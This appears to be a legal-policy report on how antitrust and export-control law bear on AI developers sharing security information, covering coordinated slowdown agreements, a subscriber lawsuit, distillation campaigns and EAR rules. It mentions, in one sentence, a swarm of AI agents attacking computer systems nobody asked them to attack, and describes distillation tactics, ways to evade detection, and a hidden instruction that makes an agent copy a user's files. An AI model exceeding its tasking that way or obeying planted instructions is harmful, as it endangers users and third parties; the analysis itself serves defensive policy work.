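If competitors agree to hold back their next models, they are restricting output, which courts ordinarily condemn per se. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned AI companies about output restrictions. A delay doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of AI that anyone sells, but it leaves customers for several months with a worse product than competition would have given them.

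A court might hesitate to apply the per se rule to such an unfamiliar agreement. Felstead draws two possible exceptions from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), one for types of arrangement that courts lack experience with and one for products that can't exist without some agreement among competitors. College football fits the second because teams can't play each other without common rules. AI developers would struggle to use that exception, since each can build a model without any rival's consent. Their better argument is that courts have never examined a delay based on safety tests.

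Much depends on how the developers arrange the delay. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then stop work on similar models until adequate safeguards exist. They described four versions, and Felstead considers how antitrust law would apply to each:

- Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and face only public pressure. This raises little concern, provided that no hidden understanding exists.
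- Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to stop when any of them reports a failed test. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would apply the per se rule.
- With a mutual auditor, each developer makes a separate agreement with the same outside tester and promises to stop when the tester says so. One company's failed test still halts another's work. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests could support an argument for the rule of reason.
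- Under pausing requirements, a law or regulation orders the developers to stop, and obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

In all four versions, the other developers could receive the same warning about the same failed test. The legal risk comes from what they have promised to do about it. (The Schiff-Banks bill, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026 to protect the sharing of AI security information, has its own provision on coordinated delay.)

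OpenAI's charter makes a promise of this general kind. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. A company can make such a promise alone, but the charter also provides for "case-by-case agreements", and an agreement with a rival to stop competing would clearly fall under section 1.

### Whether safety can justify a restraint

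Developers sued over an agreed delay would want to argue that it made the public safer. Their main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding whether that prediction was correct.

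Applied to an agreement to slow down AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Under the rule of reason, a court considers whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and leaves aside whether it is good for society in other ways.
2. When Congress passed the Sherman Act, it decided that competition serves the public, and this judgment covers quality and safety as well as price.
3. Defendants therefore can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition in their market is dangerous.
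4. Developers who agree to slow down because racing is dangerous are making that argument.
5. A court therefore can't weigh the safety benefit against the harm to competition, however large the benefit may be.

The first and third premises are well settled. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court relied on the engineers' case when it rejected the argument that social goals other than competition could excuse restraints on college athletes' compensation.

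The second premise is questionable economics. Competition rewards safety when buyers care about it and can judge it, but the victim of an engineered virus may never have bought anything from an AI company. The engineers could have made the same point about people walking past a badly designed building. The Court nevertheless wrote that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", so anyone who wants an exception because the market fails to protect bystanders has to persuade Congress to create one.

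Most replies dispute the fourth premise instead. Developers can describe the benefit as a better product, as they would when defending an exchange of jailbreaks, rather than say that competition is dangerous. A federal appeals court was receptive to a similar argument in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). The Ivy League universities and MIT had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The court told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had improved the quality of education and widened students' choice.

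The quality argument works well for exchanging jailbreaks or developing a common test, but much less well for a joint delay. Customers who prefer a carefully tested model can buy from a developer that takes its time, even if its rivals don't wait. The developers would have to explain why customers can't be trusted to make that choice. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from dentists who had jointly withheld X-rays from insurers. The dentists said that insurers would misuse the X-rays and patients would get worse care.

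Developers could also argue that a restraint is "ancillary", meaning subordinate to a lawful collaboration and reasonably necessary to make it work. Felstead cites *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), in which two retailers had agreed to share a building and not to sell certain of each other's products there. The appeals court applied the rule of reason because the retailers might not have invested in the building without that promise.

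Several promises that help developers share security information would probably qualify as ancillary restraints. A recipient might promise not to publish a jailbreak until the sender has fixed it, or to keep a report away from its sales staff. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. If they did the same with unreleased models, each might reasonably agree to hold its release for two weeks while the other finished testing. An industry-wide agreement to delay releases so that safety research can catch up is different, because the delay is the whole purpose of the agreement.

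The experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce disagreed about how broadly the engineers' case applies. One thought it arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and feared that if safety could count, companies would soon ask courts to consider many other social goals. Others believed the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. This disagreement matters little for jailbreak reports, because sharing them hardly harms competition.

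### Amodei's proposal and the lawsuit that followed

These questions became practical on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. "Pacing" would mean that companies kept making progress but took enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirmed they had done so.

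Amodei proposed three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to, was to give outside evaluators access similar to employees' access. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would require government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

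The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded with approval that same day, according to a lawsuit described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei had suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

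Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on September 18, six days after the essay appeared. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order on behalf of paid subscribers nationwide. They do not challenge the exchange of jailbreaks, attack indicators or other security information.

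According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and rely on public statements and press reports. They say that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance. They also argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation.

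In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement from a similar sequence of events. The manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they restrict cheaper cinemas. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew the others had received it. The distributors complied, and the Court held that accepting such an invitation was enough to form a conspiracy.

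The film distributors, however, had changed their contracts, while the AI executives endorsed an idea. In the statements that Stan and Huamani report, no company committed to a date, a length of delay or a capability limit. Altman's "work" could mean shared safety standards rather than a slowdown. Amodei had also written that the most legally difficult coordination would need the government's help, which reads more like a request for permission than an offer that others could accept immediately. If the companies later slowed down, each could say it had its own reasons.

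Proving damages would be difficult too. Subscribers would have to show what improvements they would otherwise have received and what those were worth, and there was little to measure after six days. The claim for a court order is more plausible because it requires only a threatened injury. The waiver request can't itself be the violation, because companies have a protected right to lobby for favorable rules, even anticompetitive ones. The plaintiffs can still try to use the request as evidence of what the executives intended.

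As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand internal documents about contacts between the companies, possibly including messages between security teams. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep conversations about jailbreaks separate from conversations about pace.

### The request for an exemption

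Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. This goes well beyond the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei described in September. The administration called the bid "moat-digging," accusing the companies of using safety to protect themselves from competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

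Congress was divided over an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Senators sought to add one to a defense bill, according to the headline of Gold (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption.

Critics outside government made a similar case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks. Amodei helped such critics by writing that coordinated pacing would let developers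 do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which to an antitrust lawyer sounds like companies agreeing not to take each other's customers.

Supporters of coordination argue that if one developer slows down alone, its rivals will overtake it and the world may be no safer. Employees of several leading companies made this point in a July 2026 statement, which cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called for government support. The worry is reasonable and explains why developers want an agreement, but not why they should write the terms themselves. A legislature could impose the same delay on everyone, with public debate and without giving competitors a reason to negotiate in private.

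Some lawyers think the argument over a waiver has made the law look more restrictive than it is. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than that argument suggests. Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce also opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. Companies that only want to exchange jailbreaks have little to gain from a fight over permission to slow down together, and may find it harder to get modest assurances while their request is confused with that one.

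At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law that would include a "speed limit" on using new models to improve their successors. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before putting a new frontier model to that use, and delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, but the training delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage if competitors keep going. Because Anthropic made these commitments alone, they involve no agreement under section 1. If its rivals publicly promise to match them, plaintiffs could again argue that the promises amount to an offer and its acceptance.

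## Does antitrust law deter useful sharing? The case of distillation

People who want clearer antitrust rules for AI security usually cite adversarial distillation. If antitrust law deters useful sharing, the evidence should be easiest to find in this case, because the same operators have attacked several companies, the companies have published unusually detailed figures, and the director of the FMF has told Congress what its members avoid discussing.

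### What the companies disclosed

Google and OpenAI both published warnings on February 12, 2026. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning, but did not say who was behind it. OpenAI wrote to a House committee and repeated an accusation it had made against the Chinese company DeepSeek a year earlier.

Anthropic gave much more detail on February 23 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without looking suspicious. The accounts stood out as a group because they sent variations of the same prompts, shared payment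 methods or were active at the same times. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

By September, Anthropic had reported further attacks by seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Moonshot accounted for over 23 million in the same months, and DeepSeek for over 12 million in two weeks of July. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the counting periods differ, so it's hard to tell how fast distillation grew. Outsiders also can't inspect the records Anthropic used to make these counts.

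How much the Chinese companies gained is less certain. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February figures contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. One stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 model used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, and CNAS concludes that the extracted text would exceed this by orders of magnitude even if the three companies divided it. But DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges. If they were of average length, it collected at most about 4 billion tokens, less than it had used in that stage of R1's training. The comparison works much better for MiniMax, which made far more of the exchanges.

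### Why each company sees only part of a campaign

An operator can query the same OpenAI model through OpenAI's service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's cloud, and each company then sees only its own share of the traffic. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts or a model's answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of what people do with Claude there.

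Intermediaries further obscure who is using a model. Routing services such as OpenRouter give customers access to many companies' models through one connection, and the developer may see only the routing service's name. "Transfer stations" resell access without permission, often through servers in Hong Kong or Singapore, and mix distillation queries with ordinary customers' questions.

In one campaign described in Anthropic's September report, Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, collected answers from another leading American developer's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Neither Anthropic nor the other developer would have seen the whole operation in its own records. Anthropic also found that some accounts Alibaba was using had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a clue from one investigation can help with another.

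CNAS proposes that companies pool four kinds of indicator, none of which discloses what a customer wrote:

| Indicator | What companies would compare | How an operator can disguise it | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Email addresses, payment cards, billing addresses | Buy or steal other people's credentials | Who a rival's customers are |
| Network origins | The internet addresses that requests come from | Route traffic through home connections or rented servers | Little, unless the address belongs to a known business |
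| Behavior | Volume, timing, repeated templates, sudden moves to a new model | Mix in ordinary requests | How heavily customers use a product |
| Hashed prompts | Short codes that a program computes from the prompts | Reword the prompts | Very little |

By comparing hashes, two companies can discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash, so the companies would need a type that produces similar hashes for similar texts. CNAS based its proposal on an existing forum in which internet platforms compare hashes of terrorist content.

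A match would still not prove wrongdoing. The Frontier Model Forum warned in *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) that people also use the common extraction methods for harmless purposes, which makes detection "a significant technical challenge".

### The April announcement and the June testimony

On April 6, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would share information through the FMF to detect Chinese distillation and report on it publicly. They were unsure how much they could share, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law, but that assurance did not cover information that reveals business details or affects prices.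 It might not cover exchanging a lot of user data about distillation either. FDD raised the possibility of prosecutions, but a civil suit is the more realistic risk.

Meserole, the FMF's director, went further before the House subcommittee on June 4. When Representative Vince Fong asked about the spread of Chinese models, Meserole answered that the information needed to counter distillation was scattered across the industry (transcript by Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He said that because of antitrust law, the FMF had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He added that it had not discussed how to counter distillation at all.

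In written testimony, Meserole asked for guidance on both antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The answer to Fong, however, blamed only antitrust law.

Three FMF members promised in April to share information about distillation, yet two months later the FMF still found it delicate to discuss how to identify distillation. The April plan may have barely started. The companies may also have been sharing specific indicators but avoiding general discussion of methods. Or they may have been sharing more outside the FMF, since Meserole spoke only for that organization. Anthropic had already written in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers.

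The FMF's silence about countermeasures is easier to justify than its caution about detection, because a discussion of how to respond to distillation can turn into a boycott. Discussing how distillation appears in a company's records is much more like reporting a jailbreak, and the law almost certainly permits it. If lawyers are discouraging that too, antitrust law is deterring companies from sharing information that it does not forbid them to share.

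### The case for a chilling effect

The argument that antitrust law is holding back the defense against distillation has four steps:

1. Several companies each hold part of the information needed to detect and stop a campaign.
2. They would share it if they were confident that sharing was legal.
3. Doubt about antitrust law is the main thing stopping them.
4. Clearer rules would remove the doubt, and the companies would share more.

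Even if the companies hold different pieces of information, they may not want to exchange them, or something other than antitrust law may be stopping them.

### How much pooling would help

The campaign against two American developers and Anthropic's February investigation are both good evidence that the information is divided among companies. In Anthropic's case, industry partners had seen the same operators on their own platforms and in some cases helped confirm who they were.

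On the other hand, one company can discover a lot on its own. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers using data attached to their requests. It also caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. Some of the missing information belongs to cloud providers and routing services, and Amazon's privacy promise to its customers would remain a problem even without antitrust law.

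A company can't easily keep up with new accounts alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. A rival that had already seen the second pool could have warned Anthropic, but only a fast warning would have helped. If an operator replaces its accounts every three days, a list of them that takes lawyers a week to approve is useless by the time it can be shared. Legal doubt can therefore do harm by delaying sharing, even if the lawyers always approve it.

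### Reasons to keep quiet

Developers want to stop distillation, but they may not want to help their rivals stop it. CNAS reasons that strengthening a competitor costs a developer more than the extra usage fees are worth. However, a developer can benefit when attackers turn to its rivals instead. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. A developer with good defenses can thus send attackers to its competitors, and it may lose that advantage if it explains how the defenses work. The advantage is limited, because a Chinese model distilled from a rival's product will compete with every developer. Even so, Just Security, which argues strongly that antitrust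 fears deter sharing, concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

Embarrassment is another possible reason companies don't warn each other about distillation. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and a company would be reluctant to tell a competitor that it had been serving a Chinese rival on that scale. There is no direct evidence that embarrassment has held back such a warning, and Anthropic's decision to publish the figures and admit that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning had worked counts against the idea. But a company can wait to publish until it has improved its defenses, while a warning helps rivals most when the weakness is still open and disclosing it is most embarrassing.

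### Evidence that legal advice limits sharing

Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research center and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary in April that "private conversations suggest" company lawyers recommend limiting coordination to avoid antitrust liability (Toner 2026). Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say the same off the record, and that in-house lawyers don't find the law clear enough to let technical researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. The Institute for Law & AI predicted this in a 2024 analysis, on the grounds that the companies' legal teams avoid risk.

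These accounts are credible, partly because they fit the incentives of in-house lawyers and partly because Meserole spoke publicly and from direct knowledge. But several may come from the same few legal departments, which would make them less independent than they seem. None identifies a particular warning that a lawyer blocked. The antitrust expert told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the lack of an exemption could chill useful conduct, but was answering a question about slowing the release of new AI capabilities, so the remark is weak evidence about sharing indicators.

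Some of the people making the argument also have a stake in it. The Just Security article comes from people who worked through the Law Reform Institute to develop their own legislative proposal and advise the sponsors of the Schiff-Banks bill. AI companies support the FMF, and those that later sought an antitrust exemption benefit if people believe antitrust law prevents safety work. Law360 reported that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts these companies' sincerity, and their stake makes that doubt reasonable.

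They apply less well to the June testimony. Meserole gave it three months before Amodei called for pacing, and in it he asked for guidance rather than an exemption. Guidance can also specify what companies must not share. The FMF has a policy against lobbying, although asking Congress for legal clarity is fairly close to lobbying.

A better reason to doubt that antitrust law is the main obstacle is that the companies already share information. Anthropic was passing on distillation indicators in February. When it later broke up a network of fake dating apps that used several developers' models, it gave the relevant findings to the other developers. Findings about fraud are likely to include account details, which are among the more sensitive things competitors can exchange. Just Security's claim that American companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation is therefore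 too strong, and the same article later describes some limited collaboration through the FMF.

The Stored Communications Act, which restricts what online services may disclose about their customers' messages and records, could also explain part of the hesitation. It has exceptions, including one for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but CNAS considers it unsettled how they apply when a whole industry shares indicators. A lawyer worried about this statute would give the same advice as one worried about antitrust law, and an employee might not remember which law was behind it. Meserole also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to the government could become public. That possibility gives companies another reason not to share it.

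Worry about antitrust law probably makes sharing narrower and slower. CNAS says roughly this when it writes that legal uncertainty "slows" coordination. There is much less evidence that antitrust law matters more than rivalry, privacy law and private contracts.

### What clearer rules would change

Supporters of clearer rules point to ordinary cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share warnings because their lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies issued a statement that April to reassure companies, and Congress passed the 2015 Act 20 months later. The agencies' finding is evidence that legal advice can deter harmless sharing, but there is less evidence that clearer rules increase sharing. Just Security gives no figures for how much sharing increased after the statement or the Act, and it argues that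 the statement left enough uncertainty to make the Act necessary.

AI companies get mixed signals from the government. The National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA recommend that providers share intelligence about distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, but none of these agencies decides whether to bring an antitrust case. In September a top American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether those collaborations were a problem, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported. That remark would do little to reassure a cautious lawyer, though it wasn't specifically about sharing indicators.

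Even if clearer rules led to more sharing, distillation might not fall much. CNAS gives two other reasons why current defenses fall short. Intermediaries can disguise each kind of signal, and attackers adapt quickly. Toner told the Senate that it was unclear how much distillation matters and how feasible it is to defend against. Meserole testified that American models' lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months while distillation spread, and thought the two were connected. They may well be, but Toner considers several other causes at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese engineers. Measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same model with and without the extracted data, which CNAS expects would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

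### What nobody has measured

Anthropic has counted accounts and exchanges, but nobody appears to have published a count of the warnings that antitrust law prevented. The companies could produce one by recording how often their staff asked to share something about distillation, how long lawyers took to respond, which requests they refused and which law they cited.

If lawyers at the six FMF members received 100 such requests in a year, approved 90 within two days and refused the other ten because they proposed joint blocking, antitrust law would be doing little damage. If they refused 60, and half of those involved only lists of network addresses, the damage would be serious. The public testimony is consistent with both cases. The FMF could publish such totals without naming a customer or describing a weakness. Comparing the totals before and after any new guidance would show whether the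 guidance had worked.

As of early December 2026, no federal or state agency is known to have brought an antitrust case against AI developers for sharing security information. The subscribers' lawsuit from September concerns an alleged agreement to slow down. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring to a company considering whether to send a list of indicators, because it isn't clear that companies have been sending such lists freely. Their lawyers may have stopped these exchanges before enforcers could object to them.

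## When sharing security information counts as an export

Export control law applies whether or not the sender and the recipient compete. A jailbreak report that an antitrust lawyer would approve at once can still need a license if it contains the wrong technical detail or reaches the wrong engineer. To find out, a compliance lawyer works through five questions about the Export Administration Regulations (EAR):

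1. Do the EAR cover this information at all?
2. Is it software or technology?
3. Which entry on the control list describes it?
4. Who will receive it, and where?
5. Does an exclusion or a license exception apply?

### What the EAR cover

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, with some exclusions. But a covered item doesn't necessarily need a license. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, and covered items that aren't on the list are labeled EAR99. An EAR99 item can go almost anywhere without a license. The main exceptions are embargoed countries, forbidden uses such as weapons programs, and recipients on government blacklists. The Chinese AI company Zhipu has been on one of these blacklists, the Entity List, since January 2025, so an American developer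 would need a license to send it technical details of a flaw in both companies' models, even if the details were only EAR99.

Information counts as an item only if it is "technology", which roughly means information that someone needs to develop, produce, operate or maintain something. All other information is outside the rules. The email addresses and payment details from a distillation campaign (item 2) don't help anyone build or run anything, and neither does a bare test score (item 3). The two items that cause the most antitrust trouble therefore raise almost no export control questions. The difficult cases are the jailbreak report (item 1) and the weights or exploit code (item 4).

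Programs are software, whether they are in source code, which programmers write and read, or object code, the translated version that a computer runs. The rule on sharing with foreign nationals inside the United States applies to source code but not object code. Model weights don't fit either category well. Jailbreak prompts are also hard to classify. They tell a computer system what to do, but in ordinary language, so a court would have to stretch the usual meaning of "program" to include them. If BIS instead treated a prompt as technology for operating a model, no entry on the control list would seem to describe it, so it would be EAR99.

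The model's answer is usually a bigger concern than the prompt. If a jailbreak got a model to write attack code or correct a dangerous laboratory procedure, a report that includes the full answer may contain controlled software or technology. The sender can often leave the answer out and say only that an expert found it accurate.

### Attack code and explanations of attacks

The entries most relevant to hacking concern "intrusion software". The EAR define this as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protective countermeasures, and then extracts or alters data or makes a program carry out outside instructions. The controls took effect in March 2022, after security researchers objected to a broader draft in 2015.

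BIS controls the tools that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4D004, and the technology for developing intrusion software, under ECCN 4E001.c. It does not control intrusion software itself, so a finished exploit may fall outside both entries while a memo explaining how to write one falls inside. This lets researchers exchange samples of malicious code while BIS restricts companies that sell complete hacking systems.

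Two carve-outs from the technology controls protect much of what security teams do. The first covers "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analyzing it with them. The second covers "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. Both depend on the recipient's role. If a developer's model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use, the developer can explain the flaw to the program's maker. Giving a rival AI company the same explanation may fall outside the carve-out, unless the rival runs the program itself or helps coordinate the repair. The carve-outs cover only technology, so a tool that builds or delivers exploits needs some other authorization.

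Most jailbreaks are probably not intrusion software, even if a prompt could count as software. A model that answers a forbidden question is still running its program normally, and its training to refuse is quite unlike the protections the definition refers to, such as isolating a program from the rest of the computer. Attacks on AI agents come closer to meeting the definition, because a hidden instruction that makes an agent copy files from its user's computer does extract data and may have to get past real security controls. BIS does not appear to have said how the definition applies to such instructions.

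### Codebreaking, weapons science and model weights

ECCN 5A004 covers products designed to defeat cryptography, for instance by recovering a key or the original text of an encrypted message. ECCNs 5D002 and 5E002 cover the corresponding software and technology. None of these entries excludes vulnerability disclosure, although disclosing a weakness in a cipher serves much the same purpose as disclosing one in a program.

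Tests for dangerous capabilities can involve chemical, biological or nuclear technology. Meserole noted in written testimony that the FMF's exchange covers threats of these kinds as well as hacking. Entries such as ECCN 1E001 control technology for producing listed pathogens, toxins and chemicals. Test questions written from textbooks raise little difficulty, since published information is outside the EAR. A tester's unpublished answer key or the transcript of a model correcting a failed procedure might contain controlled technology. An answer that a model assembled from a hundred published papers is harder to classify, because the combination may not be public even though each fact is, and the combination may be what makes the answer dangerous.

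Some of this material falls under other agencies' rules. The State Department controls military items through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control much nuclear technology. When one of these agencies has exclusive control over the material, the EAR and their exceptions don't apply. The EAR also restrict what Americans may do, anywhere in the world, to support chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programs.

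Model weights had their own export control entry for less than two years. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created ECCN 4E091, which would have required authorization to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the entry stayed in the regulations, and a year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, described the rule as still legally in effect. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that 4E091 was removed as of November 19, 2026.

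Unpublished weights are presumably still subject to the EAR, most likely as EAR99. A model specially trained to produce exploits might fit the entry for tools that generate intrusion software, though a general-purpose model that is good at hacking probably doesn't. BIS can also impose a license requirement on one company by letter. It did this to Anthropic in June 2026, and the restriction applied even to the company's foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

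### Who receives it, and where

BIS defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which includes carrying a laptop to London. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. A release happens when the foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing. Showing a slide on a shared screen can be enough. A file that a foreign colleague could have opened but never did has probably not been released, because its contents were not revealed.

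The deemed-export rule applies to "foreign persons," a term that excludes permanent residents (green-card holders) and "protected individuals" such as refugees, as University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains. Someone on an ordinary work visa is a foreign person. BIS treats a release to that person as an export to the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The ITAR are stricter because they count every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* shows, so the same engineer would also count as Chinese.

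Export rules treat using a controlled product differently from receiving the technology behind it. According to guidance from the University of Pittsburgh, a foreign person in the United States can operate an EAR-controlled item without a license, but access to its technology or source code may require one. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog similarly concluded that letting a foreign national use an AI model is probably not a release, unlike letting an employee work directly with its weights. A developer that wants a peer to reproduce a finding can therefore reduce its risk by offering supervised access to the model rather than a copy.

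Sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong encryption protects it all the way from sender to recipient, nobody else gets the key, and nobody deliberately stores the technology in an arms-embargoed country such as China. This rule covers only the transfer, so a release still takes place when a foreign engineer decrypts the file and reads it.

If an engineer in a developer's London office shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a citizen of a third country, BIS calls it a deemed reexport to that country. An office that may lawfully hold the technology can often share it with permanent staff from close US allies. For other staff, the office generally needs further safeguards, such as a nondisclosure agreement and screening for regular travel or business ties to arms-embargoed countries.

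### Why publishing can be easier than sharing privately

The EAR stop applying to technology once someone publishes it, which means making it available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. A developer can therefore sometimes lawfully publish information that it could not lawfully share with defenders in private. For example, if a developer sends five competitors a confidential memo on a new way to develop exploits, the EAR apply, and the developer may need a license or an exception for every foreign engineer who reads it. If it posts the memo online instead, the EAR no longer apply, even though attackers everywhere can read it.

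The rule makes more sense outside security. Controlling information that anyone can download would achieve little, and requiring a license to publish would restrict speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged limits on posting encryption source code, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The same reasoning applies to model weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

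Sharing through the FMF can't qualify as publication under the EAR, because its members may use what they receive only for listed purposes. But those same limits help the companies in an antitrust case.

The second exclusion covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Companies can do such research, and much published work on AI safety qualifies. But once a company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. A researcher may then need to check before discussing it with a foreign colleague at the same company, even if they could discuss it freely before the decision.

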